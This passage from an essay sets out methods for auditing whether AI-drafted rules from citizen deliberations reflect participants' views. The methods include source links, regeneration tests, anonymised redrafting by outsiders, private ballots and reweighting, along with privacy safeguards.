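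People should check the model's work. More than one person should judge who supported a clause, because the raters in the study by Goyal and colleagues often disagreed about whether a statement supported a proposal.

If an AI drafted the text, the organisers should have kept links to its sources. *Beyond One User and One Model* (2026) argues that every theme or summary a model writes should link to the participants' quotes behind it, so that people can check, for example, whether the model was right to merge different experiences of disability. BCause, the platform in *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026), links its generated recommendations to segments of the transcript.

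A link from a clause to a person's contribution shows that the person said something similar, but the clause may be there for another reason. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes that the system also remove one person's contribution and generate the clause again. If the clause changes, the contribution probably mattered. However, if two people made the same point, removing either contribution might not change the clause. The proposal also lets members challenge clauses that misrepresent them, and gives extra challenges to those whose views are poorly represented. The paper warns that people with more time or digital skill could dominate the challenges too. The proposal has not yet been tested in a trial.

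### Redrafting without names

For the last test, the auditor lists every argument from the discussion once, without names, job titles or speaking times. Several pairs of outsiders then work from the list, and each pair drafts a rule. If most pairs write a rule close to the group's, the arguments alone could have produced the group's text. If every pair keeps the exception for fatal doses and the group's text leaves it out, the auditor has found a likely distortion.

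One pair of outsiders is not enough, because they have opinions of their own. The original members should also vote privately between the old text and the new ones. Even with names removed, a phrase like "in my courtroom" reveals the speaker's profession, and paraphrasing it could remove the detail that made a story persuasive. The outsiders also can't use an argument that a quiet member never got to make.

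### Privacy and stereotypes

Participants may object that they came to discuss AI and did not agree to let anyone study how women or people without degrees talk. The Swiss members adopted a rule keeping internal group discussions confidential. At MIT, the ethics protocol prevents the researchers from releasing full transcripts, and they obtained each student's consent before publishing quotes. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* adds that detailed attribution could make people less candid on sensitive subjects, and suggests offering different levels of consent.

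Organisers can meet much of this objection by explaining the audit before anyone agrees to take part. A member could let auditors hear the recordings but refuse to have their own words published. An independent body, rather than the developer, should hold the recordings, replace names with codes and delete the files after a fixed period. It should break down published results by status only when it pools many groups, because an average for Black women at a table with one Black woman describes her alone.

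The worry about stereotyping is partly justified. Social background explained very little of the variation in speaking time at the event Kim studied, so an auditor has no basis for assuming that a particular man dominated or that a quiet woman deferred. Comparisons by status show how a process treated people on average, so the auditor should also look at the most talkative members and the strongest dissenters, whatever their background. If members refuse to give personal details, the tests using ballots, parallel groups and redrafting still work.

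### What the results justify

| Pattern | Response |
|---|---|
| Talk was unequal, but private ballots support the text, parallel groups agree and outsiders draft much the same rule | Accept the rule and publish the floor shares |
| Ballots support the text, but the participants differ from the population | Reweight the ballots |
| Ballots contradict the text, or a clause vanished without an argument | Rerun the decision with private ballots on competing drafts |
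| Parallel groups remain split, or advantaged members and others want different rules | Publish the disagreement, with the support for each position |

Reweighting corrects for groups being over- or underrepresented among the participants. In the example, graduates make up 40% of participants. If they make up 30% of the population, reweighting lowers estimated support for the direct-answer rule from 67% to 64%. Reweighting does not correct for deference, and auditors should not try to do so by giving quiet people's votes extra weight, since nobody knows how many of them deferred.

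A rerun works best with new groups because they have not heard the original speakers. If that costs too much, the organisers can send the original members a ballot with the missing clauses restored. The independent body should decide before the event which results will trigger a rerun.

If the organisers cannot supply the records, the developer can still use the recommendations as ideas, but should not cite them as evidence of what the public wants. The same applies if the audit finds a lasting disagreement. The developer must still choose how its model answers a parent who asks about a dose of painkillers, but it should present that choice as its own.
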